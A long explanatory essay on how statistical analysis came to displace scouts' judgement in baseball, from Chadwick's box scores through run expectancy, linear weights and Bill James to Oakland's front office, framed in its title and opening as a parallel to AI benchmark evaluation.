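# How statistics displaced scouts' judgement in baseball, and what the case shows for AI evaluation

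## Scouts and statistics before 1977

Sabermetrics is the search for objective knowledge about baseball, mostly through statistics. The American writer Bill James coined the word, and the movement took shape in the late 1970s among people who had no job in the sport. Over the next forty years, major-league clubs came to use these outsiders' methods to make decisions they had once left to scouts, who watch players and report on their ability and prospects, and to the executives who relied on those reports. The change has become a stock example of numbers displacing expert judgement. There is now a similar contest in AI evaluation between scores on benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule) and experts' own judgement of how dangerous a model is.

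### The game, and how clubs get players

Two teams take turns at bat. A pitcher throws the ball to one batter at a time, and the batter tries to hit it and run to the first of four bases set out in a square. A player who gets round to the fourth, home plate, scores a run, and the team with more runs wins. A team bats until it has made three outs. A batter is out when he takes three strikes (roughly, misses or ignores three good pitches), when a fielder catches his hit before it bounces, or when the ball gets to first base before he does. Three outs for each team make an inning and nine innings make a game, so a team normally has 27 outs to score with.

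A hit that takes the batter to first base is a single, and doubles, triples and home runs take him further. He can also reach first without a hit by not swinging at four pitches outside the target area, which is called a walk. Much of the later argument about statistics concerns walks. Since the early 1960s, each major-league club has played 162 games in a full season, and a regular player bats about 600 times.

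For the first half of the twentieth century, clubs could sign any amateur who agreed to join them. In 1935 a Cleveland scout signed the Iowa schoolboy Bob Feller with a handwritten contract, for one dollar and an autographed ball, according to an article in The Conversation. The major leagues held their first amateur draft in 1965, partly to stop rich clubs from signing all the best players. Clubs take turns choosing players, and each player can then negotiate only with the club that chose him. The draft does not cover foreign players. Most new players spend years on a club's minor-league teams, and clubs also trade players with one another.

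Until the mid-1970s a club could renew a player's contract year after year, so he could not bargain with other clubs. An arbitrator ended that in December 1975. Under the system that developed afterwards, a player earns close to the league minimum for about his first three major-league seasons, an arbitrator can set his salary for the next three, and after six he becomes a free agent who may sign with any club. A good young player therefore costs a fraction as much as an equally good free agent, so a club that judges amateurs well saves a lot of money.

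### What the old statistics counted

By the 1970s, batting average was a century old. It is hits divided by official at-bats, written to three decimals, so 150 hits in 500 at-bats is .300, the traditional mark of a good hitter. Walks count as neither hits nor at-bats, mainly because of one journalist's work in the 1860s and 1870s.

Henry Chadwick was an English-born cricket reporter who took up baseball in 1856 and wanted to make it "more scientific" (quoted in Schiff, *Henry Chadwick*). In 1859 he drew up a box score, a table of what each player did in a game. In 1864 he remarked that such figures would correct the impression left by showy players and bring out the "modest but efficient worker". *Henry Chadwick Award* (Thorn, 2010) treats this remark as the beginning of sabermetrics.

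The first averages, runs per game and outs per game, came from cricket. Chadwick saw that a batter's runs depended on the teammates who followed him. According to *How Bases on Balls were Scored* (Hershberger, 2018), Chadwick proposed in 1866 to count the bases a player gained by his hits, which is close to what people now call slugging. He soon dropped the idea because fielders then threw so wildly that a double might be only a single and an error. Instead, he counted the times a batter reached first base on a clean hit. Even that required the scorer, who had previously only recorded events, to judge whether the batter had earned the base or a fielder had given it to him.

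In 1871 a newspaper correspondent named Hervie Dobson suggested dividing hits by times at bat. Several clubs did so by 1874, and the new National League followed in 1876. The Baseball Hall of Fame's *Henry Chadwick* credits Chadwick with inventing batting average, but Schiff and Hershberger do not. Walks were then rare, under one a game for most of the 1870s, and everyone regarded them as the pitcher's mistake. The league's scoring rules for 1877 stopped counting them as at-bats, on the reasoning that a batter who never got a fair pitch had no chance to hit. In 1887, at the players' request, the leagues tried counting a walk as a hit. Reporters objected that a man could lead his team in batting for a week without hitting the ball, Chadwick complained that the rule had made the averages useless, and the leagues dropped it after one season. By then walks were rising toward about three a game.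 Hershberger thinks the leagues should probably have kept the 1887 rule.

The other inherited numbers have gaps too. Runs batted in are the runs that score as a result of a player's batting, so a player whose teammates are often on base ahead of him will collect more of them than an equal hitter on a weak team. Errors are plays that a fielder should have made but botched, so a slow fielder who never gets near the ball commits few. The "win" usually goes to the pitcher who is in the game when his team takes a lead it keeps, so he can get one after giving up five runs if his teammates score eight.

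Two invented hitters show what batting average can hide. Each comes to the plate 600 times.

| | Hitter A | Hitter B |
|---|---|---|
| Walks | 30 | 100 |
| Official at-bats | 570 | 500 |
| Hits | 171 | 135 |
| Doubles | 20 | 30 |
| Home runs | 5 | 30 |
| **Batting average** | **.300** | **.270** |
| Times on base | 201 | 235 |
| Outs made | 399 | 365 |
| Bases gained by hits | 206 | 255 |

B reaches base 34 more times than A and makes 34 fewer outs, more than a team gets in a whole game, and his hits take him a good deal further. His on-base percentage, the share of turns at bat in which a batter reaches base without making an out, is .392 to A's .335. His slugging percentage, bases gained by hits divided by official at-bats, is .510 to A's .361. A newspaper reader in 1970 would nevertheless have thought A clearly the better hitter.

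The journalist F. C. Lane attacked batting average in a baseball monthly sixty years before Bill James. In *Why the System of Batting Averages Should Be Changed*, Lane (1916) compared counting all hits alike to reporting the money in your pocket as "twelve coins". The National League's secretary, John Heydler, had told him that the problem was real but that nobody could put comparative values on singles and home runs. Lane first valued a single at about 0.40 of a run, because it moves the batter a quarter of the way round the bases and often helps a runner ahead of him, then cut this to 0.30 because so many runners never get home. He valued doubles at 0.60, triples at 0.90 and home runs at 1.15.

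Lane then compared two real players from the season before. Jake Daubert had batted .301 and Gavvy Cravath .285, but Cravath had hit 24 home runs to Daubert's two, and Lane's values gave Cravath 79 runs and Daubert 58. (Lane left out 13 of Daubert's singles. His tally comes to 151 hits, but batting .301 over 544 at-bats takes 164. Including them adds about four runs, which still leaves Cravath well ahead.) Lane's method was sound, though his values were guesses that later analysts replaced with measured ones.

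Lane also described sitting in the stands with an injured player at a tense moment, when the team's only .300 hitter was coming to bat. The player wished it were another man, whose average was at least twenty points lower. Ballplayers, Lane wrote, knew who the good hitters were whatever the records showed. This complicates any story of statistics correcting experts, because on this point, at least, insiders in 1916 knew more about hitters than the averages showed.

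### How a scout turns a player into a number

A scout covers a territory by car. He hears about a boy from a coach, goes to see him play, and returns several times if he likes what he sees, since he can learn little from one game. He also asks about the player's character, drive and ability to learn, which scouts call makeup. Pat Gillick, who ran four major-league clubs, told The Conversation that this means talking to the school counsellor, the coach, the teammates and other students.

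Scouts usually grade players other than pitchers on five skills: hitting for average, hitting for power, running, fielding and throwing. The standard scale runs from 20 to 80, and baseball people credit it to Branch Rickey, who ran the Brooklyn Dodgers in the 1940s. FanGraphs' *Scouting Explained* defines 50 as the major-league average and each ten points as one standard deviation, the usual measure of spread. If a skill followed the bell curve exactly, a 60 would be better than about 84 per cent of major leaguers, a 70 would be better than about 98 per cent, and about one player in 700 would reach 80. Real skills fit the curve only loosely. Some grades come largely from a stopwatch or a radar gun, though Baseball America's *Explaining The 20-80 Baseball Scouting Scale* points out that a very fast pitch with little movement may get a lower grade than its speed suggests.

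Scouts grade players against major leaguers, so a gifted seventeen-year-old may be a 30 today. The scout therefore writes a present and a future grade for each skill. A hitter marked 30/60 would be poor in the major leagues now but should become very good. The future grade matters more to the club. According to Baseball Prospectus, a baseball analysis publication, the present grade is meant to keep scouts accountable and discourage them from projecting too much. A scout who gives a future grade of 60 also has to consider how far the player is from reaching it.

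Finally, the scout gives the whole player a single figure, his overall future potential. In *The Numbers Behind America's Pastime*, an episode of the podcast Stats + Stories, the historian Christopher Phillips described scouts from the 1960s onward as averaging the separate grades. Baseball Prospectus describes a looser method, in which the scout weighs the skills case by case. Suppose an outfielder's future grades are 50 for hitting, 60 for power, 40 for running and 45 each for fielding and throwing. The plain average is 48, a little below the grade of an everyday player. A scout who sees him as a left fielder, where batting counts most, might give him 52. So scouts use judgement in combining the grades as well as in setting them.

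The draft made the single figure necessary. Before 1965 a scout who liked a boy could try to sign him on the spot. Afterwards a club needed one ranked list of everybody it might choose, drawn from scouts who had each seen different players. In the weeks before the draft, the scouting director meets with the scouts to settle the order, and a scout who wants his player higher has to defend the grades to colleagues who are pushing their own players. The club keeps the reports and can later compare them with how the players turned out. Farther Off the Wall's *Day 7 of 30 baseball book reviews for April 2019* (2019) describes a 1976 report on the high-school catcher Mike Scioscia. The scout used a 2–8 version of the scale and projected him as an average or better major leaguer, more for his aggressiveness and arm than for his running. Scioscia went on to catch for the Dodgers for more than a decade.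 But fewer than one in ten of the thousand-odd players whom clubs drafted each year ever appeared in a major-league game.

### Phillips against Lewis

Michael Lewis's *Moneyball* (2003), the best-seller about the Oakland Athletics, gives the best-known picture of scouts, and it is very different. In the book, old scouts, whom Lewis likens to "a Greek chorus", chew tobacco and admire a prospect's "good face", while young Harvard graduates with laptops work out who can play.

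Half of the argument in Phillips's *Scouting and Scoring* (2019) is that scouts had always worked with numbers. Phillips called them "audacious quantifiers" in a university news article about the book, also titled *Scouting and Scoring* (Simmons 2019). The people who kept baseball's statistics mostly counted events, while scouts put a number on ability itself, which is bolder. Scouts did this through forms, files and procedures. In a review of the book, the mathematician Goodman (2020) picks out the line "Good scouting meant good paperwork". The Baseball Hall of Fame holds 58 boxes of scouting reports dating from 1943 to 2012.

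Baseball statistics also depend on human judgement, as Morris (2019) explains in a review of *Scouting and Scoring*. Craig Biggio hit 668 doubles in his career and Nap Lajoie, a century earlier, hit 657. On some of those doubles, the official scorer had to decide whether the batter had earned second base, had hit a single and moved up on a throw, or had profited from an error. The scorer is a local person, often a retired sportswriter. Once thousands of these rulings go into a table, the totals look like plain facts and readers forget that anyone made the rulings.

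Phillips is right about the procedures, and "numbers against intuition" is a poor description of where the two sides started. But that doesn't make the two kinds of judgement equally reliable. An official scorer rules on a play he has just watched, using a written definition, and his mistakes are small beside a season's total. Losing five doubtful hits would lower Hitter A's average from .300 to .291. A scout's grade predicts what a teenager's body and mind will be like in five or eight years, and analysts later found faults in those grades. Expressing a forecast as a number makes it easier to compare and check, but no more accurate.

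In his 2019 *New Yorker* essay *Twist and Scout: What Baseball Teaches Us About Measuring Talent*, the critic Louis Menand observes that Lewis gives many cases of scouts getting a player wrong where the statistics had him right, and that Phillips gives few of the reverse. He adds that Phillips seems to sidestep the main revelation of *Moneyball*, that for decades baseball people had revered tactics that had little to do with winning, such as the stolen base and the sacrifice bunt (giving up an out to move a runner along). Luu's *Misidentifying talent* supports Lewis's account of scouts commenting on players' faces. It reproduces notes on players as good as Derek Jeter and finds scouting reports full of remarks about faces and physiques. A scout could grade a player's arm as a 55 and comment on his jaw on the same form.

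### A statistician on the payroll

Branch Rickey, who gave scouts their rating scale, also hired baseball's first full-time club statistician. Allan Roth was a Montreal salesman of ties and suspenders who compiled hockey and baseball figures in his spare time. In 1944 he cornered Rickey at the Dodgers' training camp, asked for ten minutes of undivided attention, and followed up with a four-page letter (McCue, 2014, *Allan Roth*). Roth won Rickey over with his opinion that runs batted in meant little unless one also knew how many runners the batter had had a chance to drive in, and from which base.

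Visa trouble kept Roth from starting work until Opening Day of 1947. From then until 1964 he recorded nearly every pitch of every Dodgers game by hand, and spent at least five more hours a day breaking the results down by ballpark, by left- and right-handed pitching, and by day and night games. His charts showed that the popular outfielder Dixie Walker was hitting more and more balls to the opposite field, a sign of age, and Rickey traded him. Walker hit .316 the next season and .282 the one after, so the warning was right but a year early. Roth also found that in 1948 Jackie Robinson had driven in a larger share of the runners on base than any other Dodger in the lineup. The manager moved Robinson to fourth in the batting order, where he drove in 124 runs in 1949 and won the league's Most Valuable Player award.

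In 1954 *Life* magazine ran an article under Rickey's name, "Goodby to Some Old Baseball Ideas", built around an equation that was plainly Roth's work. Its eight terms covered batting, pitching and fielding, starting with on-base percentage and a measure of extra-base power. Rickey dismissed fielding averages as useless and runs batted in as "not only misleading but dishonest", and Morong (2010) notes that he meant to have his scouts look for power hitters because of the formula. Scouts would then have been following statistics half a century before *Moneyball*. But Rickey had moved to Pittsburgh by then, and the historian Alan Schwarz, quoted by McCue, concluded of the equation that "No evidence exists that anyone took it seriously."

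In Brooklyn the new manager, Charlie Dressen, politely accepted Roth's reports and threw them away. The club moved Roth to the press office and then to the radio booth, where he fed facts to the announcers. He kept some influence, though. The Dodgers' owner, Walter O'Malley, told a reporter in 1955 that Roth's figures helped with decisions, even trades. In September 1959, with the pennant at stake, Roth persuaded the manager to swap two starting pitchers because one of them was much better at night. The Dodgers won both games and then the World Series. The club fired Roth in 1964 over a private matter. Through those years he was the only full-time statistician at any club, and he answered letters from strangers who were working on the same problems at home and publishing the results themselves.

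## 1977 to 2001: outsiders build better measures and clubs ignore them

George Lindsey, a defence consultant in Canada, was one of the people working on these problems at home. He wanted to know how many runs a team could expect from any point in a half-inning (one team's turn at bat). His father recorded the scoring in more than 6,000 half-innings during the 1959 and 1960 seasons.

At any moment there are no, one or two outs, and runners can occupy the three bases in eight different ways, which makes 24 situations. For each one, Lindsey took all the times it had come up and averaged the runs the team went on to score before its third out. Analysts call this average run expectancy. He published the results in 1963, and Albert, in *Beyond Runs Expectancy*, reprints them:

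| Runners on | No outs | One out | Two outs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No base | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| First | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| Second | 1.19 | 0.67 | 0.30 |
| Third | 1.39 | 0.98 | 0.36 |
| First and second | 1.47 | 0.94 | 0.40 |
| First and third | 1.94 | 1.12 | 0.53 |
| Second and third | 1.96 | 1.56 | 0.69 |
| All three | 2.22 | 1.64 | 0.82 |

### What a bunt costs

In a sacrifice bunt with a runner on first and nobody out, the batter taps the ball softly and is put out at first while the runner reaches second. Managers regarded this as a success, but it reduced the runs a team could expect to score. The average team scored 0.81 runs in the rest of the inning with a runner on first and nobody out, and only 0.67 with a runner on second and one out, a loss of 0.14. A club that bunted this way 70 times a season would lose about ten runs. The loss grows when hitters are better, because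 outs are then worth more. In Baseball Prospectus' table for 2003, the same bunt lowers a team's expected runs from 0.919 to 0.706, a loss of 0.21.

The same subtraction gives the value of a stolen base. With nobody out, a runner who steals second raises his team's expected runs from 0.81 to 1.19, a gain of 0.38. If he is thrown out, the bases are empty with one out and expected runs fall to 0.24, a loss of 0.57. He therefore has to succeed 60 per cent of the time to break even.

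Lindsey's *An Investigation of Strategies in Baseball* (1963) also accounted for the fact that a team tied in the last inning needs only one run. It used a second set of data, on how often teams won from each score and inning, and found that the most valuable runs were the one that ties the game and the one that puts a team ahead. Combining the two sets, Lindsey worked out the situations in which a bunt or a steal was advisable. He warned that his figures described a "mythical situation" in which every player was average, and he left the adjustment for real players to "a shrewd manager who knows his players". Half a century later, the economist Andrew Zimbalist made a similar point in Scientific American's *Take Me Out to the Run Expectancy Matrix Analysis*, that what is true on average may not be true in a particular case. The table showed that bunting as a habit was wasteful, though not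 that any given bunt was wrong, so a manager who still wanted to bunt now needed a reason specific to the situation.

### A price for every event

The table can also put a value on hits. A leadoff single raises a team's expected runs from 0.46 to 0.81, so it is worth 0.35 of a run. If a single brings home a runner from second with nobody out, the team has scored one run and can expect another 0.81. It could expect 1.19 before the hit, so this single is worth 0.62. Analysts average these values over all the singles in a season to get the value of a single. They do the same for every other event and call the results linear weights.

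Pete Palmer took the idea furthest. He was an engineer at the defence contractor Raytheon, where he ran the computer for a radar on an island off Alaska that tracked Soviet missile tests. He also used the computer for baseball at lunch and after work, and nobody minded, according to Defector's *The Forgotten Men Behind The Ideas That Changed Baseball*. From 1969 he put players' season records on punch cards, working back to 1871, which took nearly two decades and more than 100,000 cards.

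Tangotiger's *Batting Runs*, a page on the analyst Tom Tango's website, gives the recent version of Palmer's formula:

Batting Runs = 0.47 × singles + 0.85 × doubles + 1.02 × triples + 1.40 × home runs + 0.33 × (walks + times hit by a pitch) − about 0.3 × outs

Palmer set the number of runs subtracted for an out separately for each league, so that the league's total came to zero. A hitter's total is therefore the number of runs he added compared with an average hitter who batted as often. In 1916, F. C. Lane guessed that a single was worth 0.30 runs and a home run 1.15. Both values were too low, but he was right that a home run is worth about three or four singles.

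By this formula, Hitter B is the better of the two invented hitters from the previous section, despite his lower average. Hitter A, who batted .300, had 146 singles, 20 doubles, 5 home runs and 30 walks. These were worth about 103 runs, but his 399 outs took away about 120, leaving him 17 runs below average. Hitter B, who batted .270, had 75 singles, 30 doubles, 30 home runs and 100 walks. These were worth about 136 runs, and his 365 outs took away about 110, leaving him 26 runs above average. Palmer had also found that ten extra runs over a season bring a team roughly one extra win, so Hitter B was worth about four more wins a year with the bat than Hitter A.

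### Bill James's formulas

Bill James, who reached similar conclusions, was in his twenties and working as a night watchman at a food cannery in a small Kansas town when he put together the first *Baseball Abstract* in 1977. It had 68 pages of figures compiled from newspaper box scores. He sold it through a small advertisement, and about 75 people bought it. He printed a new one each year until a New York publisher took over the series in 1982, and it became a bestseller. Readers liked the prose as much as the tables. James would start with a common belief in baseball, work out what would have to be true if it were right, and check that against the numbers.

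His best-known measure of hitting is Runs Created:

Runs Created = (hits + walks) × total bases ÷ (at-bats + walks)

Total bases are the bases gained by hits. To score, a team has to get men on base and then move them round, so the formula multiplies a measure of the first by a measure of the second. Palmer and Dick Cramer, a chemist at a drug company, had each independently found nearly the same product, on-base percentage times slugging percentage, and they published it together in 1974.

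The formula can be tested on the 1998 New York Yankees, who had 1,625 hits, 653 walks and 2,598 total bases in 5,643 at-bats. Multiplying hits plus walks (2,278) by total bases and dividing by at-bats plus walks (6,296) gives 940 runs. The Yankees scored 965, so the formula was off by less than 3 per cent, even though it does not account for the order in which the hits came.

James's other famous formula turns runs into wins. He called it Pythagorean because its squares reminded him of the theorem about triangles:

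Share of games won = runs scored² ÷ (runs scored² + runs allowed²)

The 1998 Yankees scored 965 runs and allowed 656. Bill James's formula estimates the share of games a team wins by dividing the square of its runs scored by the sum of the squares of its runs scored and runs allowed. For the Yankees this gives 68.4 per cent, or about 111 wins in 162 games. They won 114. James later replaced the square with a power of 1.83, according to Baseball Graphs. The new power fits teams in general better, although for these Yankees it gives about 108 wins, which is further off.

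### The test against team totals

These measures gained authority through a test that anyone could repeat. Anyone could calculate each measure from the hits, walks and outs of many team seasons, then check how closely it followed the runs those teams scored. Everybody agrees on the run totals, and every club adds another case each year.

Batting average is a poor guide to how many runs a team scores. Over about twenty recent seasons, FanGraphs' *The Triple-Slash Line Conundrum by Era* found that it accounted for only 36 per cent of the differences between teams in runs scored. Adding on-base percentage to it raised the figure to 67 per cent, and adding slugging percentage instead raised it to 84. The Hardball Times' *Run Estimation for the Masses* ran a similar test on eight of the newer measures. Runs Created had a correlation with runs of .964, which means it accounted for about 93 per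 cent of the differences. The sum of on-base and slugging percentage, which takes a few seconds to work out, had a correlation of .955.

The best formulas differ so little that their inventors' quarrels look minor to outsiders. James disliked linear weights, and Palmer wrote ten-page letters telling strangers why they were wrong. A columnist argued in Baseball Prospectus' *Spreading the Word* that it hardly mattered which new measure people in the game used, since any of them beat the old ones.

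The team test shows only that a formula works for whole teams, but people mostly wanted to use it on single players. Tangotiger's *Tango on Baseball Archives* shows how that can go wrong. If a team has 15 total bases in a game and 13 of its 39 batters reach base, Runs Created gives 5 runs. One more single makes it 16 total bases and 14 of 40, or 5.6 runs, so the formula values that single at 0.6 runs, compared with Palmer's figure of 0.47. Because Runs Created multiplies total bases by the share of batters who reach base, each extra hit counts for more when there are already many others. Applied to one star, the formula overrates him because it treats him as if he batted in a line-up of copies of himself.

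The test also uses hits and runs from the same season, so it shows how well a statistic explains runs that a team has already scored. A club signing a player wants to know how he will perform next year, so it needs a statistic that is consistent from year to year. If a number reflects a skill, players who are high in it one year should tend to be high in it the next. Cramer had applied this check in 1977 to the belief that some hitters perform better in important moments.

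### Adding up a whole player

Palmer's full system, which Tangotiger's *Linear Weights System* outlines, estimates how many runs a player was above or below average in batting, running the bases, fielding and pitching. It adjusts for the position he played, since good hitters are harder to find among shortstops than among left fielders. It adds up the runs and divides the total by the number of runs that make a win. In 1969 Palmer used an early form of the system to pick an all-time team for *The Sporting News*. It rated Babe Ruth 124 wins better than an ordinary player over his career. The magazine thought the piece too complicated for its readers and didn't run it.

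Wins above replacement, or WAR, which fans now see on statistics websites, descends from this system but uses a lower baseline. Compared with the average, a man who plays all season at an average level is worth zero, the same as a man who never plays. But average players are scarce and expensive, and a club that loses one usually has to replace him with somebody from the minor leagues. WAR therefore measures each player against that cheap replacement. An average player who bats 600 times is worth roughly 20 runs, or two wins, more than the replacement.

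Suppose Hitter B is a slow left fielder. He has 26 runs for batting and loses 2 on the bases, 4 in the field and 7 for playing an easy position. Adding the 20 for replacement gives him 33 runs, or 3.3 wins. Hitter A is a fine shortstop. He has minus 17 for batting and gains 3 on the bases, 10 in the field, 7 for position and 20 for replacement, for a total of 23 runs, or 2.3 wins. The gap between them is about four wins on batting alone but only one win overall. Fielding and position account for 14 runs each of that change, and baserunning for the other 5. The fielding figure was by far the weakest part of the calculation, and two honest analysts could easily differ by ten runs on A's fielding. The records clearly showed everything a batter did, but for a long time all they showed of a fielder's work was the balls he got to.

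### Hobbyists and their records

Sixteen people met in Cooperstown, New York, in the summer of 1971 to found the Society for American Baseball Research, or SABR. James later made the word sabermetrics from its initials. Most of the founders cared about history and had little interest in formulas. Bob Davids, who had called them together, didn't know what to do when Palmer and Cramer began sending him articles full of equations, so he suggested as a compromise that they form their own committee. It began work in 1974 with five members, only two of whom were active.

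They had no access to the clubs, but for most purposes they didn't need it, because newspapers had printed a box score of nearly every major-league game since the nineteenth century. Cramer copied out whole seasons from old issues of the *Boston Globe* in the basement of the Harvard library. Where a box score left out the walks, he calculated them from the other figures.

Box scores leave out the order of events, though. Making a table like Lindsey's, or seeing how a player hit with runners on base, requires an account of each play. The company that kept statistics for the leagues had such accounts and wouldn't share them, so in 1984 James asked his readers to make their own. In Project Scoresheet, volunteers around the country recorded every play of every game on a common form and pooled the results for anyone to use. In 1989 David Smith, who wanted the same for past seasons, founded Retrosheet,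 which now keeps an annotated list of research done with its files. One of his first large collections came from the Baltimore Orioles, who had saved about thirty years of scorebooks covering some 4,000 games. Smith got permission to borrow and copy them through Eddie Epstein, an analyst on the club's staff.

A night watchman could use public records to check the decisions of a general manager (the executive who builds a club's roster). He could look up which players the club had traded, how they performed before and after, and whether the runs they produced justified the praise they had received. Other hobbyists could then check his work. Outsiders could therefore test what clubs believed about major-league hitters. But clubs kept their scouting reports private, so outsiders could neither refute the scouts' forecasts of schoolboys nor learn from them.

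### Pitchers and luck

In January 2001 Voros McCracken, a student in Chicago, published the oddest result of the period in Baseball Prospectus' *Pitching and Defense*. He had been trying to separate what a pitcher does from what his fielders do. Walks, strikeouts and home runs involve no fielder, or hardly ever. When the batter hits any other ball, the fielders have a say. McCracken took the hits from balls of that kind and divided them by the number of such balls:

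(hits − home runs) ÷ (batters faced − home runs − walks − strikeouts − batters hit by a pitch)

He expected good pitchers to have low figures, and found "little if any difference" among major-league pitchers.

Greg Maddux allowed hits on balls in play at one of the lowest rates in baseball in 1998, one of the highest in 1999, and a low rate again in 2000. Pedro Martinez went from one of the highest rates in 1999 to the lowest in 2000. Both were among the best pitchers of the time. McCracken then matched pitchers who were similar in walks, strikeouts, home runs, age and other respects, but who differed widely in hits allowed. If preventing hits on balls in play were a skill, the pitchers who had allowed few should have continued to do so. The next year batters hit .292 on balls in play against the high-hit group and .291 against the others, and the two groups gave up earned runs at the same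 rate. The rate for a pitcher's team-mates predicted his rate the next year better than his own previous rate did.

In 2000, Dave Burba allowed 199 hits and had an earned run average of 4.48. McCracken recalculated that season using Burba's actual walks, strikeouts and home runs but average results for everything else, and got 185 hits and an earned run average of 4.13. A club could use this method to sign pitchers who had been unlucky and let other clubs overpay for those who had been lucky.

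McCracken wrote that the usual response was "You're insane." Everyone who has played baseball has seen a pitcher fool a batter into a weak pop-up and a bad pitch get hit for a line drive. Coaches teach pitchers to get weak contact, and the finding seemed to imply that pitchers couldn't control this. Many readers also mistakenly thought he was claiming that all pitchers allow the same number of hits. A pitcher with many strikeouts allows fewer hits because batters hit the ball less often. Some of the best pitchers had even made remarks that supported him. Maddux had called a long run of scoreless innings mostly luck, and Martinez had said that what happens to a ball once it is hit is up to the batter.

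McCracken did overstate his claim. Answering readers in Baseball Prospectus, he conceded that pitchers probably differ "a little", and in 2002 he wrote that the differences were real but mostly too small to matter. Tom Tippett, who made a baseball simulation game and needed the right answer for it, followed James's suggestion and tested the question on a much larger body of data. His *Can pitchers prevent hits on balls in play* (2003) covered every pitcher since 1913, nearly 30,000 pitcher seasons.

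Charlie Hough was the clearest exception. He threw the knuckleball, a slow pitch with almost no spin that wobbles on its way to the plate. On the 11,586 balls batters put in play against him over his career, he allowed 299 fewer hits than his team-mates would have. Chance would produce a gap of more than 93 hits only about one time in twenty, and 299 is more than six standard deviations from zero. Among the 351 pitchers with at least 6,000 balls in play, more than 12 per cent had results that chance would produce less than 1 per cent of the time.

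Tippett's year-to-year results mostly supported McCracken. In 7,486 pairs of consecutive seasons, the correlation from one year to the next was .73 for strikeouts, .66 for walks and .29 for home runs. For hits on balls in play it was .16 when Tippett compared a pitcher with his league and .09 when he compared him with his team. These low correlations are consistent with pitchers having a small amount of skill at preventing such hits. A regular starter might have 550 balls in play in a season, and if each has a 29 per cent chance of being a hit, luck alone will typically move his total by about 11 hits in either direction. Tippett found that even the most successful pitchers saved only a few hits a year, which adds up over twenty seasons but is almost invisible in one. The advice to clubs to distrust a pitcher's hit total from last season was therefore still sound.

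Tippett's finding about failed pitchers is more awkward for McCracken. Those who faced fewer than 1,000 batters in their careers allowed 17 more hits per thousand balls in play than the league average. McCracken himself had suggested that scouts might be weeding out the pitchers who couldn't prevent hits, so that the survivors all looked alike. If so, the statistic varied little among the survivors partly because scouts had already removed those who were worst at preventing hits, and a club that fired its scouts because of it would have made a bad mistake. I would not put too much weight on the 17, though, because some of those pitchers were merely unlucky and lost their jobs for it, which pushes the figure up.

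### The few who got inside

Earnshaw Cook, a retired engineer, published a book of baseball probabilities in 1964 and took his ideas to four club executives, who by his account "did not even want to hear about them". Clubs employed few analysts between Cook's day and 2002, when *Sabermetricians slowly being added to the inner circle* (Neyer) surveyed them in a single column.

Eddie Epstein was an economist who read one of James's books and thought he could do the same. He was working for the Orioles' publications and on radio when the club's treasurer took him on as a consultant in the late 1980s. He wrote a report on the 40 players the club had under major-league contract, and within 18 months, he says, everything in it had come true. The club decided that a salary would be cheaper than his fees. Its general manager then went on listening to other people. After the 1990 season Epstein urged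 the club to trade Ben McDonald, a pitcher it had drafted first in the whole country, for the young Chicago hitter Frank Thomas, and his bosses thought he was crazy. Thomas won two Most Valuable Player awards in the next four seasons, and McDonald finished his career with 78 wins and 70 losses. (Whether Chicago would have agreed is another matter.)

University of Delaware's *Baseball by the numbers* describes an event where Epstein said he had also wanted to trade a pitcher who had just won 18 games and lost 8. The details fit Jeff Ballard, who struck out only 62 batters in 215 innings in 1989. Epstein reasoned that nobody could keep winning with so few strikeouts, and the next year Ballard won 2 and lost 11. This was an early form of the argument McCracken made ten years later. These are Epstein's own stories, and he had no reason to dwell on his mistakes, but the trades he proposed are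 specific enough to check.

He blamed the background of the men in charge, most of whom had played or scouted and believed that nobody else could know the game. "In baseball, all the trees think they know what the forest looks like," he told Neyer. That is surely part of the explanation, but money mattered too. Until the late 1970s clubs could hold players cheaply, so a mistake about one of them cost little. And as long as all the clubs shared the same mistaken beliefs, no club lost ground by holding them. A general manager would also look more foolish if he failed by following a statistician than if he failed by doing what other clubs did.

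Mike Gimbel's case shows the hostility a statistician could face in baseball. Gimbel, who worked for New York City's water department, advised Dan Duquette at the Montreal Expos and then at the Boston Red Sox. In the spring of 1997 he gave a newspaper interview. According to Grantland's *Saber Rattler*, reporters mocked his beard, teeth and coat, and the first baseman Mo Vaughn complained that "You can't evaluate this game through a computer". The club distanced itself from Gimbel and let his contract lapse that autumn. An analyst at another club later said he kept his head down because he didn't want to be "Gimbelized".

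Craig Wright had more success with clubs. The Texas Rangers hired him in 1981, and he was the first person in baseball to have "Sabermetrician" on his business card. Over about twenty years he worked for more than half the major-league clubs, and he rejects the idea that they ignored him. All his contracts ran for one year, and he doubts that clubs would have kept paying for advice they didn't use. The Los Angeles Dodgers used him for ten years, and *On Paul DePodesta, Craig Wright, and rounding out the Dodgers' narrative* (Hoornstra, 2014) counts them among the first clubs to let this sort of thinking into the front office. Wright pressed them to promote Mike Piazza, a minor-league catcher whom few others rated and who is now in the Hall of Fame. In 1991 he recommended the knuckleballer Tom Candiotti, who led the club's pitchers in innings and earned run average over the next four years.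 "Ignored" is therefore too strong for the whole period, since some clubs took Wright's advice on some questions, though none reorganised itself around what he knew.

By about 1990 Wright had stopped calling himself a sabermetrician because he thought "the meaning had shifted too far from a scientific approach" and the word now referred only to statistical analysis. He regarded statistics as one tool of science, not a substitute for it. His best-known work, a 1989 study of how heavy workloads damage young pitchers, appeared in a book he wrote with a pitching coach. In 2000 the Colorado Rockies' media guide listed him among the scouts.

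## 1995 to 2006: Oakland, Moneyball and the price of getting on base

The Oakland Athletics were the first club to reorganise around the outsiders' findings, and a lawyer, Sandy Alderson, started the change. Alderson had been a Marine officer in Vietnam before he went to Harvard Law School. At a San Francisco law firm he got to know Roy Eisenhardt, who became the Athletics' president after his father-in-law, Walter Haas, bought the club in 1980. Eisenhardt made Alderson general counsel in 1981 and put him in charge of the baseball side in 1983, when he was 35. Until then, according to Twins Daily's *#12 — Sandy Alderson*, general managers had either served a long apprenticeship in baseball or been related to the owner.

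Alderson had no playing career. He kept experienced baseball men around him, but he also read Bill James and enlisted the analyst Eric Walker. *Original A's analyst discusses Alderson* describes Walker's influence on Oakland. According to Michael Lewis's *Moneyball*, Walker's main idea was that the most important number in baseball is three, the number of outs in an inning, so a hitter should above all avoid making an out.

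For years this changed little on the field. Oakland won its league three years in a row from 1988, and the World Series in 1989, with an expensive team. The field manager, Tony La Russa, had traditional views, and according to Twins Daily, Alderson would often "defer to success" when the two disagreed. Haas died in 1995, the new owners wanted to spend much less, and La Russa left that autumn. In Lewis's account, Alderson expected the next manager, Art Howe, to carry out the front office's ideas, and the minor-league teams taught every hitter that his first job was to reach base. In 1997 the club traded its star home-run hitter, Mark McGwire.

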